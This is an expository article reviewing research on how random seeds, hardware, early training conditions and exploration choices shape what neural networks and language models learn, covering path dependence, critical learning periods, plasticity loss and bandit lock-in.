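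Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind as the training data, from the MNLI collection. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526.

The other test, HANS, contains sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. That often works on MNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with the subject and object swapped, the copies scored from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The wide spread came from one of the six main categories in HANS, in which the words overlap but the conclusion doesn't follow. The copies performed reasonably consistently on the other five.

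Small differences between runs can come from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test examples was only 0.21 points. Picking the best 15% of runs on one set of examples gained only 0.09 points on another. For the larger model, the estimate was 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality. The choice of test examples might explain much of the 1.2-point range on MNLI, but not a range of 66 points.

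Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked these differences to basins in the loss landscape. They took the five of McCoy's fine-tuned models that best resisted the word-overlap shortcut and the five that resisted it least, then measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of models' weights. The loss stayed low between models from the same group but rose partway between models from different groups, even on ordinary MNLI examples, where all the models did about equally well.

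They then grouped the models using only these barriers. Group membership predicted performance on HANS much better than the sharpness of the minimum, which many researchers have linked to poor generalisation. A paraphrase task gave a similar split. Reordered units are unlikely to explain the barriers, since all the models began with the same pretrained weights and the groups matched a difference in behaviour.

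Juneja and her co-authors also tested whether the shortcut models only needed more time. As fine-tuning continued on the paraphrase task, some of those near the boundary between the groups drifted towards the better one, while those near the centre of the shortcut group became more firmly part of it. They describe the basins as traps, which is accurate for the length of these runs, but the experiment can't show whether models would eventually leave with much longer training.

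Earlier work had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay linearly connected, so pretraining seemed to determine which loss basin they ended up in. BERT's pretraining, however, evidently left open whether a fine-tuned model would use word order or ignore it, and the outcome depended on chance differences between fine-tuning runs.

### The same seed on two graphics cards

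A very small difference can apparently change the outcome. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. A planner can use such a model to try out actions before taking them. The training data came from 872 flights of a simulated lunar lander by human pilots.

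They trained one model with random seed 12345 on an Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics card, and another with the same seed, data and settings on an RTX 5090. On the 3080, the planner's average score peaked at +99 and then collapsed to about −32 by the end of training. On the 5090 it peaked at +168 and ended near +158. A modified version of the model also collapsed on the 3080 and not on the 5090. (This collapse is in the planner's score, and has nothing to do with the loss of variety that reinforcement learning can cause in language models.)

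Different graphics cards may add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because computer arithmetic rounds after each step. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Rounding differences in training are normally far smaller, but thousands of updates can amplify them. They could plausibly have caused the different outcomes, though Smolyanskiy and Shock didn't identify a cause. Two pairs of runs are also too few to show whether the 3080 is consistently worse for this seed.

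Five of eight runs with identical code but different seeds also collapsed. None of the same eight seeds collapsed on a simpler robot-arm task. As with BERT, the usual score did not reveal the problem, because the model's prediction error on held-out flights kept improving while the planner failed. In one comparison of five runs, the model with the worst prediction error late in training produced by far the best landings. Smolyanskiy and Shock tried 108 ways of predicting collapse from the model and the recorded data, and none passed their statistical test. They also withdrew a claim, made in earlier versions of the paper, that had rested on a single run.

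### Where different routes lead to the same features

In other experiments, networks learn much the same thing by different routes. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to generalise. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared grokking with ordinary steady learning on the same data in *Grokking vs. Learning*. They switched between the two by multiplying the initial weights by a constant, since larger initial weights favour memorising.

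One task was addition modulo 113, in which the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. Both kinds of network learned to represent the numbers as waves of particular frequencies. On a measure that is about 0.5 when each unit handles a single frequency, the networks that grokked averaged 0.43 and the steady learners 0.53. The other task was to classify pictures of a simulated magnet as ordered or disordered, and both kinds of network calculated the magnet's energy. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, reports the same agreement between the two kinds of network on a third task, recognising handwritten digits.

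The networks differed in how compactly they stored these features. On modular addition, the researchers could remove more of the smallest weights from some steadily trained networks than from grokked ones before accuracy fell. In the most extreme case, they cut 95% of the weights and lost 5% of accuracy, about five times the compression they achieved with grokking. That case also used a penalty on large weights that was ten times as strong, so steady training alone doesn't explain the difference. The advantage disappeared with larger batches, and the magnet task showed no clear pattern.

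These tasks may understate path dependence. Manning-Coe and colleagues designed the magnet task so that energy would be the best feature to learn, and modular addition has a well-known wave solution. On the MNLI training data, by contrast, a shortcut works almost as well as attending to grammar. Random differences between training runs can matter more when several solutions fit the training data almost equally well.

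### Does training follow a path or sample from a fixed distribution?

Researchers in AI alignment have drawn on this mixed evidence in a broader debate about how to predict what a network will learn. On the high path-dependence view, what a network learns early changes what it learns later. Once one feature does a job well enough, training puts little pressure on the network to develop another for the same job, so a small early difference can grow into a different mechanism. If this view is right, separate runs should fall into distinct groups, and a run's group should be identifiable partway through training. An early disturbance would either fade or move the run permanently into another group. A safety check on a half-trained model would also have a fair chance of remaining valid at the end of training.

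On the low path-dependence view, the data, the architecture and training's general bias toward certain solutions determine the final model, and the order in which features appear matters little. A run might seem settled on one mechanism for a long time before a better one develops and replaces it. Checks partway through training would then be less reliable, but one could predict the final model without following every stage, and two laboratories with slightly different procedures should get similar models.

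The most direct evidence for a fixed preference comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Imagine choosing a network's weights at random, over and over, and throwing away every network that makes a mistake on the training set $S$. The networks that remain will label new examples in various ways. If a function $f$ fits the training data, its share of the survivors is

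$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce $f$, and $P(S)$ is the probability that they produce any function that fits the data. This is the Bayesian posterior, and it involves no training path at all. Mingard and his co-authors compared it with $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, the share of actual training runs that end at $f$.

In the main experiment, a network learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using 10,000 images. The researchers defined a function by how it labelled 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from random starts. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide random network. They used this approximation because almost no random network would fit the data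 by chance.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions found in both samples covered 97.7% of the training runs. Several other optimisers, network types and datasets gave similar results, though some matches were looser. The average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with the Bayesian samples, so the optimiser had some effect of its own.

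This is strong evidence that most of the preference for good solutions is present before training begins, at least in small networks on easy two-way classification tasks. But it is only weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because two networks count as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary digits. They could still differ on other inputs, just as BERT models that use different strategies could look nearly identical on MNLI. The result also assumes an ordinary random start, and the random-label experiment shows that SGD started elsewhere can reach solutions the posterior would almost never produce.

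Each training run could depend heavily on its first steps even if a million runs together follow Mingard and colleagues' formula. In Pólya's urn, chance draws early on decide where each urn settles, yet we know in advance that the final shares across many urns will be uniformly distributed. We therefore can't tell from the spread of results across seeds whether an individual run forgets its history.

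SGD would need the right kind of noise to make its result independent of the starting point. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from the posterior if its noise were equally strong in all directions, constant over time and of the right overall strength. After enough training, the probability of finding the weights at a point with loss $C$ would then be proportional to $e^{-C}$, wherever they had started. Even then, as with simulated annealing, the time needed to cross a high ridge in the loss would grow exponentially with its height. Real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others and tends to fade as the network fits the data.

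### Language models trained from several seeds

Researchers have recently begun to test these ideas on language models, though mostly very small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten complete training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the initial weights and how the text was grouped into batches, so the runs can't separate their effects.

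Average accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out as abnormal, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in their loss. Individual answers varied more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between seeds on multiple-choice science questions peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Some of the disagreement probably comes from weak models guessing differently on questions they can't answer.

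Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a related pattern in the probabilities that models assign to the next token. Models trained from different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then began to converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. Predictions converged more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. If the trend continues at larger sizes, some early differences will fade with ordinary training, as the low path-dependence view predicts.

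Specific abilities can be much less predictable than the average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks the seeds at a given model size split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed. An ability that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size can therefore reflect a gradual change in the probability of success. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces these jumps to when a model learns particular attention patterns, which determine what information it brings in from earlier tokens. The study used the same five model sizes, with ten seeds each.

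A split like this may arise more because some runs take longer to develop the pattern than because they are permanently stuck without it. Suppose a pattern has the same small chance of appearing at every step and takes 100,000 steps on average. After 143,000 steps, about 76% of runs would have it and the rest would look like failures. After twice as long, 94% would have it. Training the unsuccessful runs for longer would show whether they only needed more time.

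Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of a small model and found very similar large-scale organisation, although it examined only one of them closely. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how the 14-million-parameter models use context to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. The ability developed similarly in every seed, but the attention heads most responsible for it were in different layers. A monitoring tool that checks for the ability at a fixed place inside the network could therefore work on one seed and fail on another.

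Branching training runs and testing how the resulting models behave would separate the two views better than comparing more finished models. One could take an early checkpoint from each of ten seeds, train ten copies of each with different data orders, and give the 100 finished models a test like HANS. If copies of the same checkpoint behaved alike and copies of different checkpoints did not, the steps before the branch would have determined the outcome. Training on the same material in different orders would also test whether the odds of each solution are fixed. The sampling view predicts roughly the same mix of solutions under every order, while strong path dependence predicts that some orders would favour one solution. Researchers could start with the 14-million-parameter models among the roughly 7,000 checkpoints that van der Wal and colleagues have released, since 100 runs are feasible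 at that size.

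## Can early training damage a network's ability to learn later?

Early training can lower the accuracy that a network eventually reaches, even after the original problem is gone. The random-label experiment was an extreme case, because nobody would deliberately start that way, but milder problems, such as blurred pictures or an incomplete dataset, can also cause lasting damage. Very long training on good data may also make a network slower to learn new material or quicker to lose what it has learned.

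### Critical learning periods

Covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life can permanently impair its sight in that eye, while covering it later does much less harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar critical period in artificial networks. They trained an image classifier on 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10. For the first epochs (passes through the training data), they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed fine detail much as a cataract would. They then trained on clear images for 160 epochs, however long the blur had lasted.

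When the blur lasted more than 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended with far more errors than one trained only on clear images, up to about three times as many. Achille and colleagues also moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training. It did the most harm around epoch 30, when accuracy would normally be rising quickly, and little or none later.

Some early problems had almost no lasting effect. Networks first trained on upside-down images soon caught up once the images were turned the right way up. So did networks trained with shuffled class names, where every cat might be labeled a ship, once the correct names were restored. These networks could still learn what cats look like because all cats shared a label, unlike in the random-label experiment, where each image got its own arbitrary label.

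Misleading early training can do more harm than uninformative early training. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. A network trained on blurred images learns that photographs have no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise.

In Achille and colleagues' main experiment, 160 epochs of training on clear images were not enough to repair the damage. They conclude that no amount of further training would repair it, but the experiment doesn't show that. The learning rate fell during those epochs, which might have slowed recovery, but a critical period still appeared when they kept the rate constant. One also appeared in a ResNet and in a simpler network trained on handwritten digits.

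Their explanation for the timing uses Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights would alter a network's predictions. Summed over all the weights, it is

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\,\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x$. In normal training this total rose quickly at first, then fell as accuracy levelled off. The harm done by blur rose and fell at about the same times.

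The sum over all weights is hard to interpret because it also falls when a network becomes more confident. With two labels, each example's contribution contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to one of the labels. This factor is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$.

A network trained on clear images had most of its information in the middle layers, which can process details of intermediate size, while one trained on blurred images had most of it in the last layer. If the blur ended early, the information moved back to the middle layers, but if it ended late, the distribution hardly changed.

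### Depth and competition

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found the same kind of effect in a much simpler system, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. These networks have no ReLU units that can get stuck at zero, and the researchers trained them at a constant learning rate, so neither stuck units nor a changing learning rate can be necessary for a critical period.

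They joined two pathways, A and B, whose outputs add together, rather like two eyes serving one brain. In the simplest version, every layer of pathway A has the same strength $u_a$ and every layer of B has strength $u_b$. If each pathway has $D$ layers and together they must learn a feature of strength $s$, then A changes according to

$$\frac{du_a}{dt} = u_a^{D-1}\left(s - u_a^D - u_b^D\right),$$

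and B follows the same rule with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The bracket is the error that remains, which both pathways share. The factor in front of it means that, with two or more layers, the stronger pathway learns faster.

Suppose $s = 1$ and both pathways start with layers of strength 0.1. Something blocks B until A's layers have reached 0.2, after which both can learn. The equation then gives these final shares:

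| Layers in each pathway | Share learned by A | Share learned by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The same head start matters far more in a deeper network. Once A and B together reproduce the whole feature, no error remains, so further training on the same data cannot change the split between them.

Kleinman and colleagues checked this in a network with four layers per pathway. When they blocked pathway B for the first 150 epochs, pathway A learned every feature. Blocking B from epoch 750 to 900 had no effect, and blocking it between those two periods affected only the features that the network had not yet learned.

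In another run, A was also prevented from learning one feature. After the block ended, B learned that feature and no others. B had therefore kept its ability to learn, but A had left it almost no errors to correct. This is an example of the mechanism behind the high path-dependence view.

The two-pathway model doesn't explain why blur lowers accuracy, because the pathways together still learn everything. To explain it, Kleinman and colleagues used a second task, filling in the missing entries of a table, as a film service might predict the ratings a viewer hasn't given. Training on a different table first could make the predictions worse. This happened when features learned from the first table fit the known entries of the second well enough but gave wrong values for the missing ones. The harm was greater in deeper networks.

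Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, propose a way to estimate when a critical period ends while training is still going on. They measure how far the weights $\theta^i$ at epoch $i$ have turned away from the random starting weights $\theta^0$:

$$1 - \frac{\theta^0 \cdot \theta^i}{\lVert\theta^0\rVert\,\lVert\theta^i\rVert}.$$

The weights turn quickly at first and then more slowly. Fukase and colleagues place the end of the period where the slope of this curve, measured over five epochs on rescaled axes, falls to 45 degrees. They chose that angle because it worked in early trials. They trained on three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch until that point and on fewer afterwards, which cut training time by up to 60% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

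The method identifies when extra data augmentation no longer helps enough to justify using it. A network might lose its ability to recover from training on blurred images at a different time.

### Warm starts

A company that receives new data every day could save a lot of computing by continuing training from yesterday's weights, a method called a warm start. Ash and Adams tested warm starts in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) by splitting a dataset into two random halves. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on both halves together. They trained a second network on all the data, starting from random weights.

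| Network and optimiser | Dataset | Test accuracy from a fresh start | Test accuracy from a warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | SVHN (house numbers) | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

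On CIFAR-10, both ResNets fitted the training images equally well, so the damage showed only in test accuracy. A few epochs on the first half of the training data were enough to cause it. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, showed no significant damage.

These gaps may be larger than in ordinary practice, because Ash and Adams used a small, fixed learning rate and no data augmentation. In the random-label experiment, adding momentum or augmentation removed most of the damage. When Ash and Adams tried larger learning rates and smaller batches, some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones. But those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so the first round of training had little lasting effect.

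One likely cause is an imbalance between old and new images. The network already fits the old ones, so they produce small gradients, while the new ones produce much larger gradients and dominate the early updates. The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, called shrink and perturb, reduces every weight and adds some random noise before the next round:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\theta_i + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

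In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying all the weights by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the output scores by $\lambda^L$. The ranking of the labels stays the same, but the network's predictions become less confident. Suppose a three-layer network with two possible labels scores the correct one 5 points higher, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the lead falls to 1.08 points and the probability to about 75%. The loss on this familiar example rises more than 40-fold, so the example contributes to learning again.

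Ash and Adams tested the remedy on a ResNet that received 1,000 new CIFAR-10 images per round. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a little noise, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch every round and took much less time to train. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking slowed training and did not fully close the gap. Shrinking only the last layer did not solve the problem either. An outside intervention that takes little compute can therefore reverse this kind of warm-start damage.

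The finding is compatible with the success of pretraining. When Ash and Adams moved a network from one dataset to another, the earlier training often helped if the second dataset was small, but as they used more of it, training from scratch often worked better. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of these two approaches.

### Why might a network lose plasticity?

Warm starts mostly affect how well a network generalises. Plasticity loss is a broader problem, in which a trained network becomes less able to learn new material, whether or not it remembers the old. Researchers measure it by training copies of different checkpoints on the same new task for the same number of steps.

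Reports of plasticity loss go back more than two decades. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed how severe it can become. They trained networks on long sequences of tasks, some made from the ImageNet photographs and some from reinforcement learning. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. (Resetting part of the network is a common response in reinforcement learning, as a later section explains.)

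One suspected cause is inactive units, such as ReLU units stuck at zero, which recover only if earlier layers change what reaches them. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how active each unit is and periodically gives new random weights to some of the least active ones, so inactivity is no longer an absorbing state.

Large weights can also slow learning. Many networks rescale the signals between layers, so doubling the weights that feed a rescaled layer leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient for those weights. Because the weights are also twice as large, one step of plain SGD changes their direction only a quarter as much.

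A third possible cause is loss of rank, in which a layer's responses to different inputs come to vary in fewer independent directions. Researchers often measure it with the effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the responses' total strength. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

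A high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn, however. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by constructing networks that have a high rank but can't learn a new task. With 100 possible inputs, for example, such a network can have an effective rank of 98, while the new task depends only on the two missing directions. Its gradient is exactly zero, so it never improves at any learning rate. On the same task, a sufficiently wide network with random weights would remove nearly all the error in one step.

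Wang and colleagues designed these cases to make a logical point, and real training may rarely produce them. They propose a different measure, optimization readiness, which combines the size of the gradient on the new task with how consistent it is from batch to batch. In two standard small-scale tests, it was more reliable than the older measures at ranking checkpoints by their ability to learn.

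### Plasticity loss in language models

Much of the earlier evidence came from small networks and artificial tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models trained on ordinary text. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table that turns tokens into numbers.

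Each model studied English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle on new text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. They scored it by the area under its loss curve, so a model that learned Vietnamese faster got a lower score. They also reset the optimiser before each language, which rules out leftover optimiser state as the cause of any decline.

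The larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because practice with other languages helped. Eventually every model started to get worse. The researchers called the turning point the onset of plasticity loss:

| Parameters | Onset (number of 5-billion-token tasks) | Tokens seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion |
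| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion |

They summarised these figures with the formula

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks before onset and $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size would multiply the time to onset by about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that larger models delay the problem with diminishing returns.

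The table clearly shows the delay, but the diminishing returns are less certain. The exponent is based on eight models and has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could plausibly be 1, which would make onset proportional to model size. The formula also fits some models poorly. It predicts onset after 32 tasks for the 53-million-parameter model, but the observed onset was after 54.

A model can pass onset and still learn at least as well as it did at the start. The 27-million-parameter model did best after 80 billion tokens, but its score took until 320 billion to become worse than it had been after the first cycle.

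Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also describe the measured harm as relatively small, and note that it was often hidden by differences between the languages a model had just been trained on. In the three smallest models, the choice of preceding language changed the Vietnamese score by about 2%. To find when the harm began, the researchers had to limit their tests to points just after training on languages with similar effects, and smooth the results.

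None of the usual explanations accounted for the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning even though its share of inactive units stopped rising. The weights of the 106-million-parameter model shrank for 12 cycles after its decline had begun. Some attention heads began to spread their attention almost evenly over the text or to focus on very few positions, but neither change matched the timing of the decline across models. Resetting inactive units, as continual backpropagation does, might therefore address only part of the problem in language models.

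### Does gradual change prevent it?

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that much of the research exaggerates plasticity loss by changing tasks abruptly. In one test, they trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. After 50 abrupt changes, the network's accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to chance.

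They then made each change gradual by fading the old labels into an even mixture of all labels, and then fading the mixture into the new labels. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout the test when the transition was made in steps of 2%, but steps of 50% helped much less. In a text task where the network had to learn a series of ciphers, gradually replacing old examples with new ones also preserved most of its ability to learn.

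Liu and Mou's explanation is that a gradual change moves the valleys in the loss landscape slowly enough for gradient descent to follow, whereas an abrupt change can leave the weights in a poor valley of the new landscape. They prove that gradient descent keeps up if every step is small enough, but the proof assumes that the weights start in a smooth, bowl-shaped valley and that each change only shifts or stretches the landscape slightly.

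Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. All three still eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, which suggests that abrupt changes are not the whole cause. The 27-million-parameter model took about 475 billion tokens to score worse than in its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages changed.

The two findings are consistent if abrupt changes cause most of the severe losses and long training alone causes a milder one. Even among abrupt changes, the size of the loss depends on the task. When Liu and Mou scrambled the images' pixels instead of their labels, accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks, probably because the network could reuse some of what it had learned.

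### Pretraining for too long

A related problem can appear when developers fine-tune a language model after very long pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance was about that of a model pretrained on half as many tokens.

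OLMo-2-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The two OLMo-1B checkpoints also differed in learning rate as well as amount of text, because the learning rate fell throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights, the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. Beyond a certain point, this greater fragility outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining.

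Their analysis of a two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Pretraining learns strong features first and weak ones later. Suppose the network has $d$ inputs and outputs, and someone adds noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight after pretraining. In the idealised case, learning one more feature of strength $\sigma$ before the noise changes the expected final loss by

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

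Learning the feature helps the network but also adds something that noise can damage. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the final loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Once only weak features remain to be learned, further pretraining raises the loss after the noise.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights less randomly than adding noise does, but the small models followed a similar pattern. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these 30-million-parameter models on six tasks, using the learning rate that worked best for each. Beyond some amount of pretraining, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting general web text on four of the tasks. On two, they also got worse at the fine-tuning task itself. Much of the harm is therefore increased forgetting, although some of it looks like plasticity loss.

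Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues see their results as consistent with these findings. Their formula predicts that plasticity loss begins at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model, close to the 2.5 trillion at which OLMo-1B began to decline. For 7 billion parameters it predicts about 9 trillion, well beyond the range in which OLMo-2-7B showed no decline. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, so models of that size may already have passed the point where plasticity loss begins. But this extrapolates to models more than 20 times as large as any in the Zyphra study, and the harm could be too small to matter in practice.

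A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can reduce the damage because it changes the weights less, but it can also prevent the model from learning the new task properly. Penalising large changes to the weights has the same trade-off. In Springer and colleagues' linear model, a stronger penalty allows longer pretraining before the harm begins, but always leaves a higher error on the new task.

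## Why can a reinforcement learner commit to an early, worse choice?

A network can keep its full ability to learn and still miss the better option because it never gets the data it needs. A reinforcement learner's choices determine its data, so an early preference can strengthen itself, much as a colour does in Pólya's urn.

The simplest setting for studying this problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. Each action has an unknown average reward, and the situation stays the same between choices. Researchers measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with choosing the best action every time. With a good method, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. If regret grows in direct proportion to that number, the learner keeps losing reward at a steady average rate.

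### A greedy learner stops collecting evidence

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, while B always gives 0.5. A greedy learner tries each once and from then on picks the action with the higher average reward so far. In 20% of runs, A gives 0 on the first try, so the learner picks B. B's average stays at 0.5, and A's stays at 0 because the learner never tries it again.

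Even after a good first draw, the learner drops A if A's failures ever outnumber its successes. The total chance of this, including runs that fail on the first draw, is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, by the standard random-walk formula. Since B's average reward is 0.3 lower than A's, the expected loss is about 0.075 per choice for as long as the learner runs. Trying each action ten times before becoming greedy cuts the risk to about 1.5%, but no fixed number of trials removes it.

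The greedy learner is in an absorbing state, and any rule that keeps returning to A would get it out. For example, it could pick at random 2% of the time, but it would then choose B in 1% of draws forever. Upper confidence bound methods waste fewer choices. They add a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t / n}$ to an action's average, where $t$ is the number of choices so far and $n$ is how often the learner has tried that action. After the unlucky start, this rule picks B twice more, then returns to A on the fifth choice.

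### Policy gradients and baselines

Policy-gradient methods keep a probability for every action, so at first sight they shouldn't have this problem. With two actions, a single parameter $\theta$ is enough. The learner picks the better action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and the worse one otherwise. After each draw it compares the reward with a number $b$, called the baseline. A reward above the baseline makes the drawn action more likely, and a reward below it makes the action less likely. If the better action pays 1, the worse one pays 0 and the step size is $\alpha$, then $\theta$ changes by

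$$\alpha(1-b)(1-p) \ \text{ after the better action,} \qquad \alpha b p \ \text{ after the worse one.}$$

The average change is $\alpha p(1-p)$ for any baseline $b$, because the terms containing $b$ cancel. People usually choose a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes learning slow when the policy is nearly certain, even if it is nearly certain of the wrong action. The natural policy gradient divides by this factor, so the changes become

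$$\frac{\alpha(1-b)}{p} \ \text{ after the better action,} \qquad \frac{\alpha b}{1-p} \ \text{ after the worse one,}$$

and the average change is $\alpha$ everywhere. Two widely used algorithms, TRPO and PPO, build on this idea.

### The chance of never choosing the better action

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved that the natural gradient can settle permanently on the worse action. With a baseline of −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so the learner raises the probability of whichever action it draws. Each draw of the worse action lowers $\theta$, the log-odds of the better action, by $\alpha/(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability of the better action. This decrease is always more than $\alpha$.

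Start at $\theta = -1$ with a step size of 1. The chance that the first draw is the worse action is 0.73. If it is, $\theta$ falls to −2.37 and the chance of drawing the worse action again is 0.91, then 0.97, then 0.99. The chance of drawing it every time, forever, is the product

$$0.731 \times 0.914 \times 0.970 \times 0.989 \times 0.996 \times \dots \approx 0.64.$$

An infinite product of numbers below 1 often comes to zero. This one doesn't, because the chance of drawing the better action shrinks by more than half at each step, and all those chances together add up to a finite number. For a negative baseline and a starting parameter $\theta_0 \le 0$, Chung and colleagues give the general lower bound

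$$P(\text{worse action forever}) \ \ge\ (1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}.$$

| Step size | Lower bound | Product worked out numerically |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.05 |

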